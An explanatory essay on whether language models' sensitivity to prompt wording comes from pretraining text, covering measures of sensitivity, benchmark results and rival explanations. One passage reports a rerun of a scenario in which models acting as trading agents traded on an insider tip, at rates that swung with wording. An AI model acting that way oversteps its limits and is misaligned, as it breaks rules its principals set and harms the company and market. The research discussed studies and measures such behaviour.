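# Does wording sensitivity in language models come from the human text they are pretrained on?

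## What is wording sensitivity, and what does it mean to say that it comes from pretraining?

Wording sensitivity is a change in a language model's output when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its task does not. "Write a word that excludes the letter b" and "Write a word that lacks the letter b" are the same task. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues gave instructions of this form to two sizes of Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the larger model's accuracy from 19% to 81% and lowered the smaller model's from 54% to 12%.

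One common explanation for wording sensitivity is that models learn it from human text. People use particular phrasings in particular settings and follow them with particular things, and a model that learns to continue human text may reproduce those associations even when they are irrelevant to the task. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them.

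### How a model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model receives the prompt only as tokens. "Excludes" and "lacks" are different tokens, so the two instructions above start different computations, and any agreement between their results comes from training.

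Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model goes through a very large text collection, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in that sum directly rewards a model for treating two synonymous prompts alike.

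The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in a quiz. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on example instructions with good responses. Preference optimisation makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and their scores determine which kinds become more likely. Post-trained models also usually use a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking in a conversation. A base model has had no such training, so the same question often reaches the two kinds of model in different formats, which makes them harder to compare.

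### How to measure the change

Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions under five wordings of the instruction. The answers below are invented, and the correct option is in brackets at the top of each column.

| Wording | Q1 (B) | Q2 (A) | Q3 (D) | Q4 (C) | Q5 (A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the right answer. | B | A | D | A | C | 60% |
| 2. Pick the right answer. | B | A | C | C | C | 60% |
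| 3. Which answer is right? | B | D | D | A | A | 60% |
| 4. Select the correct answer: | B | A | D | C | C | 80% |
| 5. Give the correct answer. | B | A | D | B | C | 60% |

Spread is the gap between the best and worst scores, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for differences in prompt format. It is still the measure papers report most readily, because it requires only ordinary benchmark scores.

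Measuring the share of answers that flip requires a reference wording. If wording 1 is the reference, the other four wordings give 20 answers, and 6 of them differ from the reference answer to the same question, so 30% of answers flip. But four of the five questions have at least one flip, so the rate is 80% when counted by question. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts answers or questions.

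The two measures can give very different results. Wordings 1, 2 and 3 all score 60%, so their spread is zero, yet wordings 2 and 3 each change two answers out of five. Under wording 5, the answer to Q4 changes from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy.

Even a flip rate misses cases where the answer stays the same but its probability moves a great deal. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built an index to catch these as well. Take $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $y_j$ be the response that the model generates to $x_j$, with a length of $L_{y_j}$ tokens. For two different prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the set, let

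$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_{y_j}}.$$

The quantity $d_{ij}$ compares the probability of a response under its own prompt with its probability under another prompt. The sensitivity on the set, written $\psi$, is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts. For example, suppose a four-token response has probability 0.40 under its own wording and 0.10 under a paraphrase. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 1.39, and dividing by four tokens gives a $d_{ij}$ of 0.35. If the probabilities are the same under every prompt, $\psi$ is zero. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over many sets of prompts. It does not measure correctness, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time can score as perfectly stable. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always release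 for closed models.

### Which changes ought to make no difference

All of these measures depend on the prompts being equivalent. Prompts that differ only in synonyms, punctuation or spacing usually are, but this still needs checking. When Mizrahi and colleagues had a person review the paraphrases they had generated with GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 10% of those for one benchmark and 16% for another were faulty. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt loses no information needed to reach it. Of the cases checked, 99.8% passed this test, with a language model as the main judge and three experts labelling a sample of the riskiest changes.

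The test suits exam questions but is less helpful for requests where tone, emphasis or presupposition can carry information. "Is this contract risky?" and "This contract isn't risky, is it?" have the same true answer, but the second also shows what the speaker hopes to hear, so a considerate person might spend longer explaining bad news. "Why did the firm's sales fall?" presupposes that they fell. A human adviser would respond to such differences, often rightly, so a model that does the same is not obviously wrong. Romanou and colleagues count adding a persona or emotional phrase as meaning-preserving, which is fair for a mathematics problem but doubtful for a request for advice.

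### Are recent models still sensitive?

Sensitivity to prompt formatting has shrunk a good deal since Flan-T5, which is an old and small model. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied only the format of prompts on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the spread was 3.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 4.5 points for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 and 19.0 for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points. Higher accuracy did not guarantee more stability, since DeepSeek V3 had a larger spread than GPT-4.1 despite answering 74% of the questions correctly, against GPT-4.1's 62%.

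Results are worse when the words themselves change. Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on them. The figures below are points of accuracy lost under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
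| Typos, spacing, split or merged words | 9.32 | 6.49 | 7.08 to 9.42 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 0.77 | 1.87 | 5.41 to 21.61 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 4.75 | 1.56 | 0.79 to 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | 5.66 | 0.38 | −0.01 to 1.18 |

Extra characters around the prompt are the closest thing here to a format change, and the two commercial models handle them far better than the open ones do, in line with Seleznyov and colleagues. They have no clear advantage on typos and spacing. The paraphrase row matters most for wording in the ordinary sense. Oddly, Claude Opus 4.5 barely changes there, while GPT-5 loses more than any of the open models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the paper points out that a machine paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language, so the small losses may understate the effect of human rewording.

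The same paper splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. One comes from hard questions, which the model fails under every wording. The other comes from questions that the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second part is the variance of $Y$ across wordings for each question, averaged over questions. In the invented table above, it is 0.144 out of a total variance of 0.230, or 62.5%. Romanou and colleagues put this share at more than a quarter for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open models. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so some changes in correctness may be the ordinary randomness of a model that gives different answers to an identical prompt. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its losses might well be smaller with more reasoning.

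The effect can be much larger for choices about conduct, which, unlike benchmark questions, may have no right answer. In *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the Aithos foundation reran a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an insider tip. It tested 36 formulations on seven models, with 300 trials for each, and counted how often the model traded on the tip. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate varied by 88.7 percentage points between formulations. Changing only the company's name, from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management, raised the rate from 43.0% to 88.3%. With 300 trials, a rate has a standard error of at most about 3 points, so chance does not explain a 45-point gap.

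The name comparison is cleaner than the full rewrites. In the example that Aithos prints, the original tip comes from "a reliable source", while the rewrite attributes it only to "a contact" and adds that the announcement will come tomorrow. A trader could reasonably take those details into account. The GPT and Claude models in the test refused under every formulation, so their spread is zero. But, as Aithos also notes, a model that is very far from breaking the rule would show no spread even if wording shifted its probabilities somewhat.

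All the models in these recent tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable of them now have successors. The tests support the conclusion that wording sensitivity persisted through several generations of models and large gains in ability, though its form varies a lot between models and between kinds of change.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

GPT-5, Claude and the other assistants in these tests went through both pretraining and post-training. Their sensitivity could have come from either stage, and none of the results above can show which. "It comes from pretraining" can mean at least three things.

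**The sensitivity is present before post-training.** Researchers can test this claim about timing by giving base models the same sets of equivalent prompts and applying the same measures. A base model that cannot do the task will score near chance under every wording, and its small spread will look like stability. The test therefore needs a task that the base model can do, perhaps with a few worked examples in the prompt.

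To say that **pretraining causes wording sensitivity** means that changing the pretraining, while keeping the network design and post-training the same, would change the sensitivity. Finding sensitivity in a base model does not show this, because it could also come from the network design, the random starting weights or the fixed method of splitting text into tokens. For example, an extra space or a typo can change the tokens before anything the model has learned affects the result, and part of the sensitivity may start there.

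A base model and the assistant made from it might both have a spread of 10 points across wordings but do best on quite different ones, because post-training changed which wordings work best. Evidence that wording sensitivity comes from pretraining therefore has to track individual wordings, not only the overall spread. The most direct evidence would come from training models that differ only in their pretraining. Another option, which takes less compute, is to give two different base models the same post-training and see whether they still differ in which wordings work best.

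The strongest claim, and the one people usually have in mind, is that human phrasing patterns in the pretraining text cause wording sensitivity. Pretraining could also produce sensitivity in other ways. A model might fail on a rare wording only because it has seen it too few times, without reproducing any link that people make between that wording and what follows. Much of the text is also code, tables and page markup, whose patterns are not habits of human phrasing in any useful sense. To isolate the effect of human phrasing, researchers would have to change which phrasings go with which continuations, keep the facts and the amount of text fixed, and test whether the model's preferences move in the direction of the change.

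The pretraining explanation needs to predict which wording will work better, because almost any preference can be attributed to something in a huge body of text. Mizrahi and colleagues compared two sizes of Flan-T5 on pairs of instructions that differed only in whether they used "excludes" or "lacks". On average across all the pairs, "lacks" lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 28 points and raised the larger one's by 46. Different sizes within a family normally learn from much the same text, so a simple association in that text should push both models in the same direction. Perhaps the larger model learned an association that the smaller one missed, but suggesting this after seeing the result does not test the explanation.

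The insider-trading results, however, hint at an effect of training text. All four models that broke the rule did so more often under the original published wording than on average across the reworded versions. Aithos suggests that the rewrites may have removed cues too subtle for people to notice, or that the models had learned from text about the original study and were imitating the behaviour it describes. In the second case, training text would have tied a particular wording to a particular continuation, but the link would come from one well-known paper and not from how people generally write. The post doesn't test either explanation.

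## How could learning from human text make a model sensitive to wording, and what else could?

The insider-trading scenario suggests that a single well-known text can affect a model. The general hypothesis is about ordinary writing habits, and it follows from the pretraining objective in a few steps.

### From next-token prediction to wording sensitivity

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation follows the exact words before it. In human text, those words often indicate the kind of document as well as the topic. "Which of the following best explains why salt melts ice?" sounds like an exam question, and is usually followed by a list of options and an answer key. The question "anyone know why salt melts ice??" sounds like a forum post, which any reader might answer. The text is usually the model's only evidence of what kind of document it is continuing, so it has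 to learn such clues to predict well.

Two wordings of one question therefore call up different mixtures of sources. Let $w$ be the wording, $a$ an answer and $s$ a kind of source, such as exam papers or forum threads. Then

$$P(a \mid w) = \sum_s P(s \mid w)\, P(a \mid s, w).$$

The factor $P(s \mid w)$ is the probability that a text with wording $w$ comes from source $s$. The factor $P(a \mid s, w)$ is how often that source gives answer $a$ after that wording.

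For an invented example, take one source that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. Exam-style wording puts a weight of 0.8 on the reliable source and 0.2 on the other, and casual wording reverses the weights. The probability of a right answer is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

for the exam-style wording and

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$$

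for the casual one. The model has learned the same facts in both cases, but the wording alone makes a difference of 18 percentage points.

The weights depend on how common a wording is in one source relative to the other. If the two sources are the same size and the exam-style wording is four times as common in the reliable one, the reliable source gets a weight of 4/5. The weight is the same whether the wording occurs a million times in total or a hundred.

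One might expect pretraining to close the gap, since salt melts ice for the same reason however one asks. It actually does the opposite. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer after the casual wording, with all wrong answers lumped together. If people in the training text got it right 66% of the time, the average loss is

$$-0.66 \ln p - 0.34 \ln (1 - p).$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.66$, where it is 0.64. It rises to 0.74 at $p = 0.84$, the best value for the exam-style wording, and to 1.57 at $p = 0.99$. So if the people who wrote the text were more accurate under one wording than the other, pretraining penalises a model for being equally confident in the right answer under both.

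The figures 0.84 and 0.66 are accuracies only if the model samples its answer from these probabilities. A model that always gives its most probable answer would be right under both wordings, and only a measure of probabilities, such as POSIX, would show the difference. On a harder question, the answer itself can change. Suppose there are only two options, and the sources are right 70% and 20% of the time. The right answer then has a probability of 0.60 under the exam-style wording and 0.30 under the casual one, so the model's most probable answer is right under the first and wrong under the second.

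The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any collection of text, however one divides it into sources, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis adds three empirical claims: that human text links wordings to answers strongly enough to matter, that models learn those links, and that the links survive post-training.

A simpler version leaves out sources. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a tutorial for general readers, expect a model to continue a prompt better the closer the prompt is to the training text. They therefore advise trying several wordings, in the hope that one is close to a pattern the model has learned well. They present no experiment, and they add that they don't think models are mere mimics. Their version and the source-mixture version often lead to the same predictions, but they differ for a phrasing that is very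 common in unreliable sources. Such a phrasing should get good answers under the simpler version but poor ones under the source-mixture version.

### Does text prediction still show in what models do?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the fullest argument that wording sensitivity comes from the human text models are pretrained on. Autoregression means predicting each token from those before it. They use the problem a model was trained to solve to predict where it will struggle on other problems. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, better when the correct answer is probable text, and, to a lesser extent, better when the input is probable text. They expected these effects even on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should not matter.

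The reasoning for answers uses Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for an input means choosing the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

In a simple cipher, only one decoded message fits the coded text. The first factor should be zero for every other message, so the second should not affect the answer. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several messages remain possible, and the model tends to choose the more ordinary sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, it got 51% of messages right if they were probable sentences and 13% if they were improbable strings of words.

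Rewording a question changes the input but not the right answer, so the relevant prediction is the one about inputs, which has the weakest support. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly in the same cipher, against 11% of improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 when it reversed lists of words, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms. These tests also kept the instruction the same and varied only the text that the model had to transform.

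Two further experiments varied the prompt more directly. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The basic prompt gave only the arithmetic. A second added a sentence describing the task as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A third added an uninformative sentence, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input." To make memorised answers less likely, the experimenters used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten. This excluded 99.8% of the temperature pairs in a sample of web text.

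Both models did much better with the Celsius sentence than with either alternative, which fits the hypothesis well. People mostly apply this function when writing about temperature, so mentioning temperature should lead the model to draw on that text. But the sentence also adds information that a person could use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. McCoy and colleagues also cannot rule out that the models had memorised even these unusual temperatures.

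The empty sentence is a cleaner test, and it also improved both models' accuracy significantly over the basic prompt. The source-mixture account does not obviously explain this. Perhaps the sentence resembles the introduction to an exercise, and exercises come with correct answers. It might equally resemble the example instructions used in post-training, in which case the effect would not come from pretraining.

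In the other experiment, the models had to multiply three-digit numbers written in different ways. GPT-4's accuracy was 46% with digits, 39% with lowercase words, 35% with capitals and 17% with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". For GPT-4, only the differences between alternating capitals and the other three formats were statistically significant. GPT-3.5 did significantly better with digits than with any of the word formats. Alternating capitals are rare in human text, but they also break words into unusual tokens, so either rarity or tokenisation could explain GPT-4's lower accuracy with them.

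A larger gap in the evidence here is that the experiments included no base model for comparison, so they cannot show that the sensitivity existed before post-training. OpenAI offered both models tested, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613, as chat models, so they had almost certainly been through post-training. *Embers of Autoregression* reasonably starts by analysing only next-word prediction, on the grounds that this phase of training is much longer, and leaves instruction tuning to future work.

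The same team later tested whether training for reasoning removes these effects (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*). They used o1-preview, an early OpenAI system trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The advantage of common tasks over rare ones mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1-preview sorted words about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order, but it did worse in reverse when every word on the list began with *i*.

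Accuracy also did not capture all of the difficulty. o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer kind made from second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer kind. A reasoning model could similarly look stable across wordings while using more reasoning tokens on some of them. The follow-up did not repeat the wording experiments, so it shows that effects of probability persisted after one kind of post-training in 2024, but not whether effects of wording did. It also assumes that o1 was trained to predict the next word, since OpenAI had not published the details.

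### Explanations that need no human phrasing pattern

Wording sensitivity might arise because language models keep differently worded versions of a prompt too far apart internally. Liu and Chu (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. If this explanation is right, the sensitivity might have little to do with which phrasings people use in which contexts.

Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the later layers compute the next token's probability. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of a particular next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line, and here it gives

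$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product on the right cannot be larger in size than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. Within the approximation, therefore,

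$$\left| \Delta \log \pi \right| \le \left\| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \right\| \cdot \left\| \Delta h \right\|.$$

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured this bound in 11 open models with up to about four billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, and the bound tended to rise through the layers in every model. In an image classifier, by contrast, the middle layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu argue that language models spread inputs of similar meaning apart, which allows the outputs to differ.

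They also intervened on the models by replacing one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, then letting the rest of the computation run. For the largest model, Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability on a set of science questions was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The replacement reduced the difference in all the models, including the base models GPT-2 and Pythia, so dispersal does not require post-training.

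This is good evidence that differences in hidden states carry the effect of wording to the output. But some reduction was almost guaranteed, because copying one prompt's state into the other's run makes the runs more alike, and copying at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which they can separate again.

The case for dispersal itself is weaker. A high bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, because a hidden state can move far in a direction that hardly affects the token in question. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the states move further apart. The comparison with the image classifier uses two different scales. Liu and Chu rescaled every vector to length one for the classifier, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling, so part of the growth may come from longer vectors rather than less similar directions.

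If models do disperse similar inputs, the network design might produce that dispersal whatever text the model learns from. Or the model might keep two wordings apart because different things follow them in human text, as the source-mixture account would predict. In that case, the Taylor analysis would describe how the effect passes through the network, but human phrasing patterns would still be the cause.

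Tokenisation is a more clear-cut rival explanation. A typo or an odd capital can break a familiar word into pieces that the model has rarely met in that order. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes of spacing, case and punctuation, and then paraphrases. One would expect this order if damage to familiar tokens were responsible. Tokenisation explains sensitivity to clean paraphrases much less convincingly. For example, "excludes" and "lacks", the pair that made such a difference to Flan-T5, are both ordinary, correctly spelled words.

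Rare wordings might also fail because the model has had too few examples to learn from. *Embers of Autoregression* gives a clear example of this with names instead of phrasings. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most in web text and for 23% of those mentioned least. A rare way of giving an instruction could fail in the same way, because the model never properly learned what it means. A finding that models do better on common phrasings would fit this explanation and the human-pattern one equally well.

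Finally, some of the sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven post-trained models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Many evaluations score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives the options, without letting it write an answer. A model about to write "The correct answer is B" may give a low probability to every bare letter, and comparing those probabilities then means little. Evaluations of written answers often search for a fixed pattern, which misses correct answers written in another form.

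Hua and colleagues compared such scoring with using a language model to judge whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning. When Google's Gemma 2 answered the ARC-Challenge science questions, its accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with about half a point under the judge. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the older scoring already accepted equivalent forms of the correct answer.

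Scoring can therefore make a model look very sensitive to wording when it is hardly sensitive at all. The Taylor analysis may have a related problem, since some of its templates end with "Answer:" and others end after the last option. A bare letter is a much more natural next token after "Answer:" than after the last option, even for a model that would eventually give the same answer to both templates.

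Better scoring did not remove the sensitivity entirely. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of science questions. Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but correctness still changed for 14% of the questions. The models always took the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain these changes, although a few annotation errors might.

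The objection is also narrower than the title suggests. The templates changed the instructions and answer format around each question but not the question itself. Hua and colleagues show that much of the resulting variation in output doesn't harm accuracy, but a change in how a model phrases a correct answer is still an effect of wording. The source-mixture account predicts such changes, for example that a model will answer an exam-style prompt with a letter and a casual one with a chatty sentence.

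### Predictions that separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict that some rewordings will change some answers. Their predictions vary on which wordings should do better and what should make the difference go away.

| Test | If human phrasing patterns are the cause | If something else is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two equally common wordings, one of them typical of more reliable sources | The wording from reliable sources does better | Rarity predicts no difference |
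| Compare a rare wording from reliable sources with a common one from unreliable sources | The rare wording does better | Rarity predicts that the common wording does better |
| Put the same statement of the source before both wordings | The gap shrinks | Rarity and tokenisation predict that most of the gap remains |
| Look at the mistakes themselves | They resemble the mistakes people make where that wording is usual | Rarity and tokenisation predict no such resemblance |
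| Pretrain the same network, with the same tokens, on text with different phrasing habits | Different wordings do best | Network design and tokenisation predict that the same wordings do best |
| Score answers by meaning | Differences in correctness remain | A scoring artifact predicts that they disappear |

The first two tests must measure how common a wording is separately from which sources tend to use it. Otherwise, the human-pattern and rarity explanations predict the same result whenever reliable sources use the more common phrasing.

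The third follows from the formula. If both prompts begin with "From the official answer key", nearly all the weight should move to the reliable source whichever wording comes next. In the invented example, accuracy would be close to 90% under both wordings. This test needs no new training, so it takes much less compute than pretraining a model twice. Any remaining gap in accuracy would count against the simple version of the account, though not decisively, because wording can also affect the answers within one kind of source. For instance, exam questions containing "always" or "never" may have different answers on average from those without.

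A model and a person can react to wording in the same way for different reasons, so humanlike mistakes don't by themselves show that a model's sensitivity came from human text. The resemblance is strongest as evidence when the mistake is specific, such as a popular misconception that the model repeats when a question is worded casually but not when it is worded like an exam question.

The source-mixture account also makes an awkward prediction about assistants. If human phrasing patterns act mainly through the choice of source, wording sensitivity should fall sharply between a base model and the assistant made from it. Post-training gives the model thousands of examples in which one consistent kind of speaker replies, and the chat template marks every new conversation as another of these. Much like the line about the answer key, this should put nearly all the weight on a single source.

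## Do models perform better on phrasings that are common in human text?

Most evidence linking wording sensitivity to training text concerns how common a phrasing is, because researchers can estimate that much more easily than what kinds of source it comes from. This evidence mainly tests the simpler version of the hypothesis, that models perform best on familiar phrasings, rather than the source-mixture account.

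### How to estimate how common a phrasing was

It is hard to count how often a phrasing occurs in the pretraining text, because developers often keep that text private and few whole sentences recur in it word for word. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) searched the training text of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, for 108 prompts that ask for the topic of a news article, and found only nine of them.

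They therefore used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A prompt has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/20. Gonen and colleagues computed perplexity over the instruction and the text to be classified, without the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 such texts.

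Perplexity measures how predictable a sentence is to a model, not how often it occurs in the training text. It therefore doesn't rely on exact matches, since a sentence can be predictable to a model that has seen only similar ones. But it also depends on the model's size and any post-training. Length can affect it too, because perplexity is averaged over tokens. Adding a few very predictable words to an instruction lowers its perplexity, even if the whole instruction is rare. In these experiments, however, length alone correlated only weakly with performance, and almost none of the correlations were statistically significant.

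The other common measure needs no model. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, define the frequency of a sentence with $K$ words as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

$$\mathrm{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}.$$

Suppose three words make up 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the words in a collection. A sentence made of them has a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Replacing the last word with one that makes up 1 in 10 million lowers the sentence frequency to 1 in 10,000. This measure ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" gets the same value as "the man bit the dog" or any scrambled version. It estimates how common a sentence's words are, which is only weak evidence of how common its phrasing is.

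Lu and colleagues also work out how the two measures relate. If the word frequencies come from the training text itself, then

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\ln \mathrm{sfreq}(x) + \delta + \eta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average error in the model's estimate of how common each word is overall, and $\eta$ is the average effect of context on how predictable each word is. If both were zero, a sentence frequency of 1 in 1,000 would mean a perplexity of 1,000. The example prompts that Gonen and colleagues list for two of their tasks have perplexities of about 10 to 26, so much of a prompt's predictability probably comes from context, which sentence frequency does not account for.

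The equation implies that the more frequent of two paraphrases has the lower perplexity whenever the difference in frequency is large enough to outweigh the two error terms. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not establish whether the model also answers the more frequent paraphrase better.

### Early results on numbers and instructions

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were pretrained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers could count directly how often each number occurs in it. Each prompt gave a few worked examples and then a question such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was always below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50. The researchers then compared accuracy on questions whose first number was among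 the most frequent tenth with accuracy on questions whose first number was among the least frequent tenth.

With two worked examples, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent numbers than for the least frequent ones. For addition, where its accuracy was much higher, the gap was 16.8 points. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when the experimenters measured frequency by how often the first number occurred within a few words of the right answer. This suggests that the model had memorized some of the multiplications or parts of them. For converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap disappeared once the model had eight worked examples and answered almost every question correctly.

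This is unusually direct evidence about pretraining, since the counts come from the real training text and the models had no post-training. But it is not evidence about wording, because changing 24 to 23 changes the problem. Common numbers are also often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say there may be confounders they did not remove. Even the rarer numbers in their test occurred millions of times, so the models had many chances to learn what each number means.

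Gonen and colleagues asked the same question about instructions. They tested three sizes of OPT, the largest with 175 billion weights, and Bloom, an open multilingual model with 176 billion. For each task they wrote between 4 and 13 prompts by hand, then expanded these to between 94 and 178 by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. When OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic, its accuracy was 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

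The familiarity hypothesis predicts that prompts with lower perplexity tend to give higher accuracy, which would make Spearman's rank correlation between the two negative (it ranges from −1 to 1). For OPT-175B, the correlation was negative on five of seven classification tasks, including −0.81 on the news task. For Bloom, it was negative on all seven. When OPT-175B translated single words from English, the correlation between perplexity and the probability that it gave the right translation was between −0.57 and −0.62 in all nine languages tested.

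Punctuation accounts for part of the correlation in the translation results, which look like the most consistent support for the hypothesis. Only some prompts put the words in quotation marks, as in *The word for "dog" in French is "*, and these had both lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts alone, the correlations were weaker, at −0.28 to −0.38, though still significant for almost all the languages. The token after an open quotation mark usually begins a word, so the mark may raise the probability of the right translation without making the model any better at translating. Hua and colleagues found a similar problem in the scoring of multiple-choice questions.

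### When the wording changes one feature at a time

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, concluded the opposite, that neither perplexity nor word frequency generally explains why one prompt works better than another. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one linguistic feature at a time. For example, they changed "Do you find this movie review positive?" to "Did you find this movie review positive?" or "Do you find this movie appraisal positive?" They ran the prompts on five models and six datasets that covered film reviews, question answering and judging whether one text follows from another.

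Small grammatical changes had effects that seem hard to explain by familiarity. On one set of film reviews, the 30-billion-weight version of OPT averaged 82.3% on prompts with "may" and 66.0% on the same prompts with "might". The effects of synonyms seem even harder to explain this way. Most of the film-review instructions used to tune OPT-IML, the instruction-tuned version of OPT, contain the word "review". Yet on the IMDB film reviews, the larger OPT-IML averaged 88.8% on prompts with "review" and 93.1% on prompts with "commentary". The smaller OPT-IML did better with "review", averaging 93.2% compared with 88.0% for "commentary".

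Leidinger and colleagues took word frequencies from a 14-billion-word collection of web pages, not from the models' training text. The larger OPT-IML tended to be more accurate with rarer synonyms on both sets of film reviews, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.47 between word frequency and accuracy. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed no significant correlation. These results are based on very few words: five for a review, four for "correct", four for "answer", and two pairs for the tasks about whether one text follows from another. A single word that a model happens to do well with can therefore determine the sign of a correlation.

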